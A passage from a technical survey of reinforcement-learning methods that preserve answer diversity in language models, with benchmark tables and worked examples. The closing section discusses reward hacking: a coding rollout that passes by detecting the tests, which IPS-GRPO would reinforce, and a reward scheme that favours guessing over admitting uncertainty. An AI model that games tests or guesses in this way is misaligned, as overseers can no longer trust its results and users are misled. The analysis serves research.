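| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

Lochab and colleagues highlight the larger DeepSeek model's result on the 2024 AIME, where its pass@64 rose from 70% to 80%, or three more of the 30 problems. Qwen2.5-7B gained more, rising from 43.3% to 56.7%. But a simpler method that adds an entropy-based bonus to the advantages reached 80% with the DeepSeek model and 60% with Qwen2.5-7B on the same test.

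UCPO leads more clearly on variety, measured as the share of expressions in a correct solution that appear in no other correct solution to the same problem. It averaged 0.215, compared with 0.182 for GRPO and 0.181 for the entropy-based bonus. Adding entropy directly to the objective lowered the figure to 0.154. This direct bonus also rewards spreading probability over wrong answers, and when all eight rollouts are correct, it is the only term driving the update.

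### Dividing the reward by frequency

IPS-GRPO, from Sinha and colleagues, divides each rollout's reward by the share of the group that reached the same outcome. IPS stands for inverse probability scaling. If A and B count as different outcomes, the opening example becomes:

| | Method A (six rollouts) | Method B (two rollouts) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from the verifier | 1 | 1 |
| Share of the group | 0.75 | 0.25 |
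| Scaled reward | 1.33 | 4 |
| Advantage | −0.58 | +1.73 |

The scaled rewards average 2, so A is below the mean and B is above it. IPS-GRPO therefore discourages a correct answer when it has more than an equal share of the group. A wrong answer in the same group would still score lower, because its reward stays at zero.

Sinha and colleagues tested this on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid answers and a program that can list them all. They trained a four-billion-parameter Gemma model and measured the share of valid answers that it found in repeated sampling:

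| Task | GRPO | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit a set of experiments | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Block structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical expressions that fit a set of observations | 9.5% | 60.7% |

IPS-GRPO also helped a tiny model that designs molecules. In the harder of two tasks, which restricted which chemical reactions could be used to make each molecule, it found 1,478 molecules above the lower of two reward thresholds, while a standard method found one.

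Dividing rewards by frequency can give rare outcomes very large weights. If an outcome appears once in a group of 64, its reward is multiplied by 64. Sinha and colleagues therefore set a minimum frequency. On the causal graphs, with groups of eight, raising this minimum from 0.1 to 0.2 affected only outcomes that appeared once, yet the share of answers found rose from 27.5% to 42.0%. With groups of 32, the same change lowered the share from 35.3% to 25.6%, so there is no simple rule for choosing the minimum.

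The definition of an outcome matters even more. If a mathematics problem has one right answer and the program compares only final answers, all correct rollouts have the same outcome. Their rewards grow by the same factor, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels it. If the program compares complete texts, every rollout is unique and the scaling also cancels. IPS-GRPO helps only when the program can detect the differences that matter. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) makes a similar point about continuous outcomes, where exact repeats are too rare for counts to be useful.

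### Rewarding quality and difference together

A trained classifier can judge whether two responses mean the same thing when no program can. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning (DARLING), which multiplies a response's quality score by the share of the other responses that a classifier judges different in meaning. In the opening example, each A differs from two of the other seven rollouts and scores 0.29, while each B differs from six and scores 0.86. DARLING subtracts the mean score but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages are −0.14 for each A and +0.43 for each B.

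DARLING also works with quality scores that are not simply right or wrong. Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 user prompts, with a learned reward model scoring quality. NoveltyBench counts how many answers to the same prompt differ in meaning, and the writing rating comes from comparisons between models' stories:

| Model | Training | Different answers on NoveltyBench | Creative-writing rating |
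|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | None | 5.28 | 636 |
| 8 billion parameters | GRPO | 2.08 | 659 |
| 8 billion parameters | DARLING | 5.49 | 905 |
| 70 billion parameters | None | 2.95 | 737 |
| 70 billion parameters | GRPO | 2.31 | 1,261 |
| 70 billion parameters | DARLING | 4.26 | 1,531 |

This is good evidence of prevention, because the smaller model clearly narrowed under GRPO and not under DARLING. The diversity reward accounts for most of the variety, since GRPO without the division by the standard deviation still produced only 2.28 different answers. Removing the division accounts for more of the quality gain. It raised the smaller model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, from 48.7% to 52.6%, and DARLING reached 55.2%.

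In one example, a 70-billion-parameter model gives more varied answers after training with DARLING but follows the user's instructions less well. The user asks for a single suggestion of where to shop for a leather wallet, without the reasoning. The original model answers "Amazon" all four times. The trained model suggests Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, but each time it adds the explanation that the user asked it to leave out.

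For mathematics, Li and colleagues combined the classifier with an ordinary verifier. Average pass@1 was 3.5 points higher than with GRPO in a four-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1.9 points higher in a 14-billion-parameter one, and pass@128 was 7.6 and 10.2 points higher. The classifier was essential, because when they rewarded unusual word sequences instead, the smaller model often earned the bonus by switching languages or commenting on the problem's difficulty, and its pass@1 fell below GRPO's.

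### Rehearsing each solution equally

UCPO, IPS-GRPO and DARLING can reinforce only solutions that appear in the current group, so they cannot bring back one that is missing. Re:Max, from d'Aliberti and colleagues, avoids this by storing one example of each verified solution the first time it appears. Training also teaches the policy to reproduce the stored examples for each problem, weighting them equally however often each solution has been found.

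Re:Max adds this rehearsal to MaxRL, and Re:Dr adds it to Dr. GRPO. On the easiest level of ModeBench, the half-billion-parameter model's average pass@8 was 90% higher with Re:Max than with Dr. GRPO, and its effective number of solutions was 1.9 times as large. That comparison also includes the switch to MaxRL, but Re:Dr, which differs from Dr. GRPO only in the rehearsal, raised pass@8 by 34 percentage points, so rehearsal itself helped. Part of the gain in accuracy may come from extra practice on correct answers, which a weak model seldom produces.

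To test whether equal weighting mattered, d'Aliberti and colleagues also rehearsed solutions in proportion to how often the policy had found them. On graph colouring, equal weighting gave about 0.6 more solutions per problem than proportional weighting, and a pass@8 6.6 points higher. Across all five tasks, accuracy was about the same with either weighting.

Rehearsal helped less on harder problems. On the second level of graph colouring, it raised the effective number of colourings from 1.04 to 1.55, so the model still relied heavily on one colouring. Re:Max also keeps only the answers that sampling has found. On the Python and meal-planning tasks, where the untrained model was already varied, a KL penalty preserved variety better.

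### Prompting for different methods

Mesh Learning prompts the policy to try different methods during training. Huang and colleagues developed it to avoid the accuracy cliffs in their strategy-collapse experiments. They had DeepSeek-V4-Pro write four short descriptions of methods for each training problem, without calculations or answers. The policy attempted the problem with each description, but had to propose a method itself during testing.

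A second component is a penalty that keeps any one method from getting too far ahead. For each method, the software measures how much the log-probability of correct solutions has risen since training began. If one method has gained 2 nats and the other three have gained nothing, a softmax over these gains gives the leader 71% and each of the others about 10%. The penalty pushes these shares back towards 25%. If all four methods improve equally, the penalty stays at zero.

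Mesh Learning scored higher than all five ordinary recipes in all eight combinations of two Qwen models and four benchmarks. The largest gain was on the 2026 AIME, where Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 43.3% (52 of 120 attempts) to 56.7% (68 of 120). The method also raised accuracy on coding problems from 52.2% to 56.4%.

The method descriptions alone did not produce these gains. With only the descriptions added, GRPO still scored 43.3% on the 2026 AIME, and DAPO fell from 43.3% to 36.6%. This suggests that the balancing penalty matters, although it may work only because the prompts supply different methods to balance. Supplying a method is also consistent with Zhou and Li's finding that narrowing happens mainly at the start of a solution. However, Huang and colleagues mainly report accuracy and pass@k, which don't measure how many methods the model uses when the prompt doesn't supply one.

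### A different penalty for leaving the base model

The usual reverse KL penalty does little to protect an answer that has become rare. Suppose the base model's correct answers are 75% A and 25% B. If the policy's share of B falls from 1% to 0.01%, the reverse divergence rises only from 0.24 to 0.29, which is nearly the value it would reach if B disappeared entirely. The forward divergence rises from 0.60 to 1.74 and has no upper limit, because it weights B by the base model's 25% share, however rarely the policy produces it.

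*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses this property in a method called DPH-RL. Before training, the base model answers each problem eight times. Problems it solves nearly every time go into a rehearsal set, where the policy learns only to stay close to the base model's correct responses. One version measures closeness with forward KL, and another with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats the two models symmetrically. On all other problems, the policy trains with ordinary rewards and no penalty.

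They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to write database queries, using problems from a benchmark called Bird. They then tested it on Bird, on a second query benchmark called Spider, and on mathematics, which was not in the training data:

| Training | Bird, single attempt | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
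| GRPO without a penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

Forward KL preserved no more than reverse KL on Bird itself, but it did better on Spider and in mathematics. Learning to write queries had made the ordinary models worse at mathematics, which the reward did not measure, and DPH-RL prevented that loss.

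Much of DPH-RL's benefit may come from rehearsing problems that the model had already mastered, rather than from the choice of divergence. The method separates these problems from the ones used for reward training, and a version with a divergence much closer to reverse KL still scored 57.9% in mathematics. Rehearsing only the 692 of 8,958 problems that the base model had solved eight times out of eight was enough to reach a pass@16 of 87.2% on Spider. Using every problem for both purposes raised pass@16 on Bird to 76.6%, above the base model, but single-attempt accuracy fell to 57.4%, below GRPO.

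### What each method needs

| Method | Information it needs | Main extra cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCPO | The policy's probability for each correct response | Almost none | 7 billion |
| IPS-GRPO | Which outcomes are the same | Almost none, if a program can compare them | 4 billion |
| DARLING | Which responses mean the same | Training and running a classifier | 70 billion (14 billion for mathematics) |
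| Re:Max | Which solutions are the same | An extra update with up to 16 stored examples per problem | 3 billion |
| Mesh Learning | Several methods for each problem | Another model writes the methods before training | 7 billion |
| DPH-RL | Which problems the base model has mastered | Eight responses per problem before training | 32 billion |

The methods that most directly measure whether two answers are the same are the hardest to apply widely. A program can compare two graph colourings exactly, but it can't easily determine whether two long proofs use the same idea. DARLING's classifier can attempt that comparison, but its training labels for mathematics came from another language model, so it may have learned that model's mistakes.

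Few studies compare these methods directly. In one that does, d'Aliberti and colleagues tested their replay methods against eight alternatives, including UCPO, and the replay methods did best on average for both accuracy and variety. The test used their own benchmark and a half-billion-parameter model, so it is weak evidence of which method would work best for long proofs or a much larger model.

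### Compared with rubrics

These methods have a clear advantage over rubrics in addressing mode collapse. A rubric gives two equally good replies the same reward, but DARLING would give the rarer one a higher reward if its classifier could distinguish them. A developer could also use a rubric to supply DARLING's quality score, combining a broader definition of quality with a direct reward for variety.

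Rubrics have the advantage when training stalls because nearly every attempt fails, since they can give partial credit before the first success, although that credit may reward the wrong thing. UCPO, IPS-GRPO and DARLING can't create a signal from a group with no correct answers. Re:Max can keep training on a success once the policy has found one. Mesh Learning has the most direct evidence on sudden drops in accuracy late in training.

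None of these methods by itself protects tone, honesty or other qualities that the reward leaves out. "I don't know" still scores zero, so guessing still gives a higher reward on average. In a group with one lucky guess, three wrong answers and four abstentions, IPS-GRPO gives exactly the same advantages as GRPO. A rubric can reward honesty directly, but only if someone thinks to include it. DPH-RL could help preserve an unscored quality if the base model's rehearsed responses already show it, but Li and colleagues tested only whether the model kept its ability to solve problems.

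Protecting rare answers can also make a faulty verifier more harmful. Suppose seven coding rollouts solve a problem honestly and one passes by detecting the tests. GRPO gives all eight an advantage of zero. If IPS-GRPO counts the trick as a different outcome, it gives the trick an advantage of +2.65 and each honest solution −0.38. Sinha and colleagues warn that broader coverage can preserve undesirable behaviour if it earns reward, and they recommend combining their method with constraints on factual accuracy and harm.
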